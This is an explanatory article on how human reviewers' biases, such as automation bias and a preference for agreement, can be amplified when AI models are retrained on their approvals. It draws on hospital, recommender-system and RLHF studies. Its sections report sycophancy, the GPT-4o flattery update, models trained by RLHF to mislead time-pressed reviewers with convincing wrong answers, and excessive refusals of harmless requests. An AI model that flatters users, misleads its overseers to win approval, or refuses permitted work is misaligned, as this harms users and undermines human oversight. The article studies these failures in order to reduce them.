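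The bias didn't spread in this way when people took the network's place. A second group of participants studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, answering "more sad" 54.8% of the time. People who worked with this second group's answers showed no significant increase in bias. Part of the difference came from what participants believed. In the last block, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.3% among participants who thought the network was another person, and 54.6% among those who saw human answers but thought an AI had given them.

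The participants saw the AI's judgment of each group of faces but not the correct answer. If they believed that the AI was better at the task, it was reasonable to move their own judgments towards the AI's. A loan officer at least hears about some defaults, from which she could learn that the AI is wrong.

Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the last group's answers. The equation gives a rough estimate that the network would have settled at about 71% "more sad" if people's own bias had stayed at 3 points, people had kept switching in a third of disagreements, and each round of training had added another 12 points. But people who follow an AI also give more consistent answers, and less noise could mean less distortion. Without a second round of training, it is unclear which effect would have been stronger.

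Another of their experiments shows that working with an accurate AI can also make people more accurate. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right, working in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one whose estimates were about 25 points too high. With the biased algorithm, their own estimates rose by about 2 points, or 8% of the algorithm's bias. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the effects were about equally large.

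Even small changes of this kind matter over many rounds. Suppose the officers in the first table, whose own error was 10,000 yuan, move a tenth of the way towards the model's error each round. With no added distortion, the officers' and the model's errors converge at 16,700 yuan if the weight on the AI is 0.5 and at 30,000 if it is 0.9, instead of at 10,000. The officers have then absorbed part of the original model's error. If training adds any constant upward distortion, both errors keep growing, because the officers' own error rises with the model's and no longer limits it.

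Removing a biased AI may not immediately remove its influence on reviewers. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute's *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) reports three experiments with a simulated medical diagnosis task. Participants who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it stopped giving suggestions. A lender that switched off a faulty model and asked the same loan officers for unaided labels might therefore find some of the model's errors in the new labels. The experiments don't show how long the effect lasts outside a laboratory session, and it may fade quickly in people who learn the correct outcomes.

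People may also be slow to object to a bias that isn't blatant. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) describes hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which participants worked with a system that favoured one racial group. Participants copied the system's preferences almost exactly when its bias was moderate, whichever group it favoured, and resisted only when the bias was extreme.

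### Hospital models retrained on their own effects

A doctor's response to a prediction can change the outcome that later becomes a label. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a case in which a model wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. The doctor believes the prediction and replaces treatment with palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. The patient then dies, so the wrong prediction looks correct in the hospital's records.

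The simulation used records from about 31,000 intensive-care stays, around 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die, Adam and colleagues changed the recorded outcome to death and used the altered data to update the model. One model started with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it wrongly predicted death for one in five survivors. The rate kept rising over 50 updates.

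The AUC, a common measure of performance, stayed almost the same. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when a model raises far too many alarms.

An updated model did better than one that never changed when the labels were clean, but worse when they were altered. Updating on only the latest data caused some of the fastest deterioration because it left fewer old, correct labels to balance the new ones.

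Adam and colleagues also varied how much their simulated doctors trusted the model. The false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors followed its predictions only half of the time. In another version, doctors trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose, which worked for one type of model but not for another. The doctors judged each model by its false positive rate on the original training data. For the second type, that rate fell because the model's threshold for predicting death had risen, so the doctors trusted it more even as it got worse on new patients. Real doctors could make the same mistake if their hospital showed them a similarly misleading statistic.

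The simulation exaggerates the danger, and Adam and colleagues call it a worst case. With full trust, 18 of every 100 patients would be wrongly labeled as deaths in the first update, on top of the 10 who really died. A hospital would notice if its recorded death rate nearly tripled. Smaller effects, or errors in labels that nobody checks again, such as a diagnosis, would be much easier to miss.

A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined what happens when people catch some of the errors. It compared two models that initially put about the same number of wrong labels into the data. One had a false positive rate of 10%, and all of its errors became labels. The other had a rate of 20%, but a random half of its errors were corrected. The second deteriorated considerably less. Random corrections leave some correct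 labels for every kind of patient, so even an imperfect reviewer can help a lot. Automation bias weakens this protection if it makes reviewers miss the same kind of error every time.

Retraining can also go wrong when the model is right and the doctor acts on it. Suppose 50 of 100 high-risk patients would deteriorate without intervention, but an alert allows staff to prevent half of those cases. Only 25 patients deteriorate, and a model trained on the new records will learn that such patients face a risk of 25%. It may then raise fewer alerts, and more patients will deteriorate. Liley, Emerson and colleagues warn about this problem for risk scores in general in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021). Researchers have also found that acting on one model's predictions can affect how other models perform later, according to the University of Michigan's *What's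 the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

The newest test is of CHARTwatch, a system in everyday use at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that warns staff when a patient on a medical ward may be about to deteriorate. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, followed 100 consecutive alerts to see how staff responded. Staff disagreed with 34 of them, and their actions afterward were related to whether they agreed. The team then estimated how retraining would affect the model if alerts prevented 10%, 30% or 50% of the bad outcomes. The 10% figure was closest to what they had observed.

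For CHARTwatch, the estimated change in AUC was under 2% at any one retraining, but the changes added up over time. Leaving out patients who had triggered an alert and then stayed well seemed to reduce the problem. The small change per retraining is reassuring about a single update, though AUC did not reveal the rising false positives in the 2020 simulation. Colacci and colleagues did the study to help decide whether to retrain CHARTwatch, so it doesn't show what happens when doctors use a retrained version. They also studied prevented outcomes and did not test whether doctors' approvals were biased.

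### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose films, products or posts for people to see, are the best-documented working systems that learn from reactions to their own output. They rank items by how likely a user is to engage with them and show the top ones. Developers then train the next version on what users click, watch or buy. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, explain how an item that gets early attention can move up the ranking and then attract still more.

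Suppose two films are equally appealing, so that half of the people who notice either one will click on it. Out of 100 users, 60 notice the film at the top of the screen and 30 notice the one below it, so the first gets 30 clicks and the second gets 15. A model that uses clicks as a measure of appeal will rate the first film as twice as appealing and keep it at the top, even if the original order was accidental.

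A loan officer who approves a recommendation is supposed to have judged it correct, whereas someone who clicks on a recommended film may only be curious. An officer's rejection is also a definite answer, but a user who doesn't click may dislike the film or may never have noticed it. There is usually no correct answer to compare the click with, and people's tastes can change because of what the system shows them. The loop in recommender systems is therefore good evidence that a model can shape its own training data, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be with professional reviewers.

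Even in this field, most tests don't include retraining, although some simulations have found that a method can work at first and fail after many rounds of it. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on fixed data without updating the model. For their own review, they searched for attempts to reduce bias that had been tested over several rounds of retraining or with live users. Only 24 of the 347 papers they screened qualified, and 22 of those were about recommender systems. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as click rates, and not fairness.

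According to a 2022 paper by Adam and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues used real records to try to separate users' underlying preferences from the effect of a recommender system on their ratings. They found increasingly strong bias in datasets built up over time on platforms that had a recommender system from the start.

### Evidence for the whole loop

To demonstrate the whole loop in a working system, researchers would have to show that an AI's recommendations biased reviewers' approvals, that a developer trained a new model on those approvals, and that the new model was more biased as a result. They would also need a comparison, such as a second model trained on labels from people who had not seen the recommendations. Otherwise, a change in the applicants or the software could explain the increase in bias.

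None of the studies discussed here does all of this. Glickman and Sharot came closest in the laboratory, but they didn't train a second network. Taori and Hashimoto retrained their models many times, but without reviewers. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that such loops had appeared in predictive policing but that nobody had yet observed them in health care. Seven years later, the CHARTwatch team was still estimating what a retrained model would do.

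House prices may offer the nearest real example outside recommender systems. The 2022 paper by Adam and colleagues cites Malik's (2020) analysis of the Zestimate, the home price estimate published by the property website Zillow. Malik found that the Zestimate amplified pricing errors, especially by inflating prices when the estimate was too high. Anchoring would be a natural explanation, since a buyer who sees a high estimate may pay more, and the sale price can then feed into later estimates. But buyers and sellers have their own money at stake, so they are quite different from reviewers who approve recommendations for an employer.

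Marin-Llobet and colleagues go further and claim that biases already compound from one generation of language models to the next, through the text and feedback people produce after using them. They cite studies in which newer models were more biased than older ones on some tests. But newer models also differ in size, training data and training methods, so a rise in bias doesn't show that feedback caused it. Their account of the loop is plausible, but they don't test it.

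The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that the loop is rare. Outside researchers would need the reviewers' answers, the training data and several versions of the same model to detect it, and companies seldom release all three.

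## Language models trained on human approval

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known products trained on human approval. Reviewers read answers to a prompt and choose the one they prefer, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A reviewer may prefer an answer because it is correct, because they like how it is written, or because it agrees with them, and the recorded choice doesn't show the reason.

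### From preferences to a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has four steps:

1. The developer takes a language model that can already follow instructions (the starting model) and has it write two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. People compare the answers and choose the best one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
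4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the last step, the reward model, rather than the reviewers, scores the answers because paying people to judge so many would cost too much. It reproduces the reviewers' tastes and mistakes as well as their knowledge.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

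P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's recorded choices as closely as possible.

Now suppose that reviewers like some feature of an answer regardless of its quality, such as agreement with the user. The score then has two parts:

r = q + b × f,

where q is the quality of the answer, f is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if not, and b is the size of the bias. If two answers are equally good and only one agrees with the user, their scores differ by b. With b = 0.2, people prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Nobody would notice such a slight preference by reading individual choices, and collecting more of them only lets the reward model estimate b more precisely.

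### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

In the last step of RLHF, the developer usually maximises

average score − β × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if both models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. The penalty coefficient β sets how much each unit of distance costs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the exact solution to this problem (their β is the inverse of the one here):

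new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(r/β).

If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the agreeing one becomes e^(b/β) times as likely as the other. With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this is e², or about 7.4.

| Penalty coefficient β | How many times as likely the agreeing answer becomes | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
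| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

With a coefficient of 1, the model agrees as often as reviewers preferred agreement. With a coefficient of 0.1, it agrees 88% of the time when reviewers preferred agreement only 55% of the time. This amplification occurs in a single round of training, before any retraining on the new model's answers.

Without a penalty, the model would always give the highest-scoring answer, so a bias of 0.001 would be enough to determine which of two equally good answers it gave. The penalty also keeps the model close to the kinds of answer that people compared, where the scores are most reliable. But it has the same effect whether an answer scores higher because of people's taste or because of its quality. An answer that is better by 0.2 also becomes 7.4 times as likely, so a developer who raises β to limit flattery gives up some of the improvement in quality too.

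Real answers are seldom equally good. If the correction is better by 0.3, it still leads by 0.1 after the bias is counted, and the model agrees with the user's mistake 27% of the time. That is down from 50% at the start, but without the bias it would have been 5%. The result also depends on the starting model. If it agreed only 1% of the time and the answers were equally good, a factor of 7.4 would raise this to about 7%.

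Shapira and colleagues also prove that the result can depend on how hard the developer optimises. Suppose that nine in ten of the agreeing answers are mildly flattering, and people prefer these to a correction 55% of the time. The rest are outrageously flattering, and people prefer them only 2% of the time. On average, the agreeing answers then score about 0.2 lower than the corrections. With a heavy penalty (β = 10), training reduces agreement from 50% to 49.6%. With a light one (β = 0.1), agreement rises to 87%, because training removes the outrageous flattery and makes the mild kind more common. An auditor who compared only average scores would wrongly expect agreement to fall in the second case.

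Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the language model write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If the language model agrees half of the time and all answers are equally good, the best of four will agree 94% of the time, however small the reward model's bias toward agreement is. When answers vary in quality, a small bias changes the choice only when the best answers are close in quality.

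### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now several generations old. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

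Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crd-workers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They used GPT-4 to record how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression to estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made people more likely to choose an answer.

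No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, but even a 56% preference corresponds to a b of 0.24, which is larger than in the example above. With β = 0.1, a b of that size would make an answer 11 times as likely.

In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers 266 misconceptions, each with two replies. One corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed convincingly. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It also scored agreement above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time, but this is partly because it gave fuller answers higher scores.

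The crowd-workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the agreeing replies didn't flatter them. They also had no internet access or other way to check facts, so their wrong approvals don't show automation bias, which involves neglecting available checks. The experiment shows that they had limited ability to tell true answers from persuasive false ones.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers (best-of-N sampling) reduced two of the three kinds that Sharma and colleagues measured. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model increasingly praised arguments that users said they liked and repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human approval in RLHF can't be the only cause.

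### How strong is the preference?

A study that counts all agreement as a fault will exaggerate the problem, because users are sometimes right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model assess both whether a user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They applied this method to three datasets of human choices. The last column below is derived from the other figures.

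| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (the dataset Sharma and colleagues used) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. They conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

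Their findings do weaken that story, but a model trained on data with a weak preference for agreement could still develop a strong one. Choosing the more agreeable answer 59% of the time corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36. Part of that gap must reflect quality, since agreeable answers to valid claims are often better and the comparison doesn't hold quality constant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the human choices, so it is unknown how much inappropriate agreement would result.

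The datasets differ most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. HH-RLHF's crowd-workers judge as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruits people in five countries to capture a range of values.

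This ordering fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. If a prompt reflects its writer's misconception, the writer will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, while another judge may not share the misconception. But the datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions to participants, so a proper test would have to randomly assign the same prompts to be judged by the people who wrote them or by others.

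Shapira and colleagues also measured reward models directly. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user states or implies a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts. Reviewers' preference for agreement may not explain every high score for a wrong answer, because a reward model without the relevant knowledge can't reliably reward a correction.

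Preferring answers that match one's own opinion differs from automation bias, because a reviewer can read both answers carefully, notice that one is flattering and still choose it. The preference is closer to anchoring, since the reviewer stays near her first view. However, none of these studies demonstrated anchoring, which would require recording that view and showing that the answers gave her good reason to move further from it than she did.

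A model can become more sycophantic without being trained on reviewers' approval. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues replaced human judges with an AI judge that scored answers against written criteria. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write the criteria. One set rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the scores. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. For 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

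A model can become more agreeable even after its training is over. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. Without the profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier test in which seven families of models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Figures like these show how common sycophancy is but can't show how much of it came from training on human approval.

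### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become absurdly flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

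OpenAI's longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. The company says the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

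A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 below an honest one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, the flattering answer trails by 0.04, and with β = 0.1 its share falls from 50% to 40%. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer leads by 0.08 and its share rises from 50% to 69%.

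OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI went ahead because of favourable results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. These tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among other measures, so part of the evidence for the new model was the same kind of approval that had helped to train it. A more flattering model could be expected to do well on that measure.

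The episode is good evidence that user approval can push a product towards flattery, because OpenAI had access to the training data and blamed its own decisions. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because OpenAI changed several things at once and outsiders can't retrain the model without the thumbs signal to see what difference it made. The users were reacting to an answer they liked, often with no recommendation to check, so they were not showing any of the four biases.

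### Wrong answers that reviewers approve

A model can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). A model either answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer, or wrote a program. The reviewers, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python, had three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct and ten minutes to judge a program. They earned more for correct judgments.

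For the story questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded the model if its code passed the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
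|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the second row, reviewers ended up wrong on 58.5% of all outputs, which is worse than guessing. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the reviewers' tests.

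Wen and colleagues' data count against automation bias as the explanation for the rise in wrong approvals, despite the resemblance. Reviewers used the full three minutes on story questions before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They checked at least as much as before but caught fewer errors. In signal detection terms, training made wrong answers look more like right ones, which reduced reviewers' ability to tell them apart.

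Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that Wen and colleagues' code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from them. The reward model never received the story. A model trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly and can raise its score only by sounding correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

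They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories and a newer language model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer raised its score at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full stories explained most of the gain. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since human judges often lack the full text too.

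The objection narrows what the experiment shows. Wen and colleagues' reviewers did have the stories and still approved more wrong answers, so the result shows that a model can learn to mislead people who are short of time when neither it nor its reward model can work out the truth. It doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. They also found cut-off text in about a third of the programming prompts, but didn't retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

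Some faults are visible only across many answers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that training on human preferences teaches a model to give unprejudiced answers to direct questions while leaving prejudice in its decisions. They cite research in which models described African Americans positively when asked, but matched people who wrote in African American English to lower-status jobs. A reviewer who saw one job suggestion at a time could approve each one without noticing the pattern. Marin-Llobet and colleagues present no new data and don't test whether reviewers' approval caused the difference between the models' answers and their decisions.

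### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied whether giving reviewers more time and better sources makes their approvals more reliable. They first reanalyzed an influential experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

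The transcripts suggest a less encouraging explanation for the factual questions. Across 399 attempts, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

That strategy can score higher than either partner alone, even if the person never checks the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives her 55% alone. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers what she knows and copies the model on the rest, she will score 76%. But on harder questions, where she knows only 5% of the answers, she will score 62%, only two points more than the model.

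The reanalysis doesn't prove that people deferred. Harder questions need more discussion and produce more mistakes, so the same pattern could appear even if the discussion helped. Recchia and colleagues didn't find this pattern in a second task, which used long stories that people didn't have time to finish. They argue that people couldn't have used the strategy there, since they would rarely have known the answer themselves.

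In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. They got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%. People who also saw the model's arguments for both answers got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

The main experiment had 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants stated how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, read an answer by GPT-4 and stated the probabilities again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave their final probabilities. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions,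 or 75%.

Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4, such as points to look up. These didn't help. Participants with the suggestions got 73% right and those without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts examined the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

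After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer. The research also raised their average confidence in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. Many said they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

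It can be sensible to trust an answer more after searching for errors and finding none. Suppose a participant starts out 75% confident that an answer is right, and that she finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, by mistake, for 5% of right ones. Her confidence should rise to 80% if she finds no contradiction and fall to 33% if she finds one. Among wrong answers, her confidence should therefore rise in 70% of cases but fall on average, from 75% to 66%.

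In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose, which is harder to justify. This would happen if people overestimated their ability to find errors through their own research. Suppose a participant believes that she would find 60% of errors but really finds only 10%. When she searches and finds no error, she becomes 88% confident in the answer, and her average confidence in wrong answers rises from 75% to 81%.

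Two other explanations are possible. GPT-4 answered only 12 questions wrong, and online sources may have been unusually misleading about them. The study also had no group that waited 20 minutes without doing research, so some of the rise could have come from participants reconsidering how often GPT-4 was right.

Recchia and colleagues call their finding confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Confirmation bias isn't one of the four biases. The finding resembles automation bias because people approved wrong answers from an AI, but these participants spent 20 minutes checking each one. It also resembles anchoring on a first impression, but anchoring means moving too little from a starting point, and participants' research moved them further towards the AI's answer. The experiment shows that time spent on research is a poor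 measure of how reliable a reviewer's approval is. Most participants had little or no expertise in these subjects, and specialists might have found more of the errors.

### Cautious reviewers and excessive refusals

Risk aversion could train a model to refuse harmless requests or add too many warnings to its answers. A reviewer who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains may prefer a refusal to a helpful answer that carries a small risk of harm, just as a loss-averse loan officer turns down loans worth making. If such reviewers' judgments led the reward model to score refusals 0.2 too high, training with β = 0.1 would again make a refusal 7.4 times as likely as an equally good answer.

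The evidence for this is thin. None of the studies discussed here measured how cautious reviewers were and then tested how their choices affected a trained model. Some of the indirect evidence suggests the opposite. Wen and colleagues cite research in which people approved flawed answers because the answers sounded assertive, a preference that would discourage hedging.

A model that clearly refuses too often may not have learned to do so from cautious people. Sharma and colleagues explain that the human choices behind Claude 2's reward model concerned helpfulness, while an AI judged which answers were harmless. If Claude 2 was too cautious, the AI's judgments would be an obvious possible cause. To test the effect of human caution, a developer could tell a random half of its reviewers that they will have to justify any harmful answer they approve. It could then train a reward model on each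 half's choices and compare how the two models score refusals of harmless requests.

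## Reducing the bias in reviews and in training data

An organisation can try to prevent biased answers by changing how people review, or correct for them later in the data. Rewards and extra time don't dependably reduce bias. A bonus for accuracy had no reliable effect in Beck and colleagues' labelling experiment, and extra time had mixed results in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments. Other measures change what reviewers see or when they see it.

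### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who has to give her own answer first can't simply accept the AI's. This should reduce both automation bias and anchoring on the AI's answer, although she may then anchor on her own.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea and two similar ones on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested and explained replacements, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to identify the right ingredient to remove. Two designs showed the suggestion immediately. Three others tried to make people think first: they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

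The table gives the share of answers that picked the right ingredient to remove. The column for correct suggestions is calculated from the other two and is approximate.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Designs that made people think first | 27% | 67% | 57% |

With the designs that made people think first, people followed 48% of the wrong suggestions, down from 64%. But they also seem to have followed slightly fewer of the correct suggestions, and since there were three times as many correct suggestions as wrong ones, overall accuracy hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs and analysed them together, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of deciding first by itself.

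Participants found these designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but those differences were not significant. Across all the designs, people who liked or trusted a system more did worse when its AI was wrong. If a company chooses the design its users like best, they may therefore catch fewer of the AI's errors.

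Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In their study, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. Half gave their judgment before seeing an AI's assessment and half gave it afterwards. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who had not yet seen it, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who had.

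The advantage mostly disappeared once the first group saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it. Only 43% then gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, and the difference was not significant. Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI. Another 32 gave the right answer, so the other 32 must have chosen the only remaining option, a "medium" probability of guilt. This looks more like anchoring, or a compromise between two conflicting opinions, than a failure to check.

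People who judged first were less accurate when the AI was right. Before seeing the AI's assessment, only 35% of them got both of those cases right, compared with 63% of people who had already seen it. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, found no significant difference like this. It confirmed that wrong assessments distorted later judgments and that judging first did little to improve the final decision. When shown the AI's assessment, 31% of people who had judged first were right in all three cases where it was wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

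Asking for a first answer therefore seems to protect that answer more than it protects the final decision. This can still help a developer who saves the first answer for training.

### Less exact risk scores

The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment were more accurate when they saw only whether the AI's risk score was above or below 50% than when they saw the exact score. Groups given a cutoff of 30% or 70% did worse than the 50% group, so simplicity alone can't explain the gain.

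Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute the gain to cases in which people would misuse the exact score. Suppose a specialist gives the AI too little weight and would refuse an applicant with a 45% risk of default, although lending is profitable whenever the risk is below 50%. If she sees only "below 50%", she can't tell this applicant from one with a 5% risk, whom she would accept, so she accepts both. The cutoff should be the score at which someone who knew only the AI's score would change their decision. For a lender that gains 1 unit on a good loan and loses 4 on a bad one, that is a 20% risk of default.

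The method should make people accept more correct advice because it pushes them towards the answer that the score implies. It doesn't target one particular bias. It also seems easier to introduce than making people decide before they see the advice. Specialists decided about 7% faster with it than with the exact score, and when they could choose, more than half preferred a simple signal or no AI to the full score.

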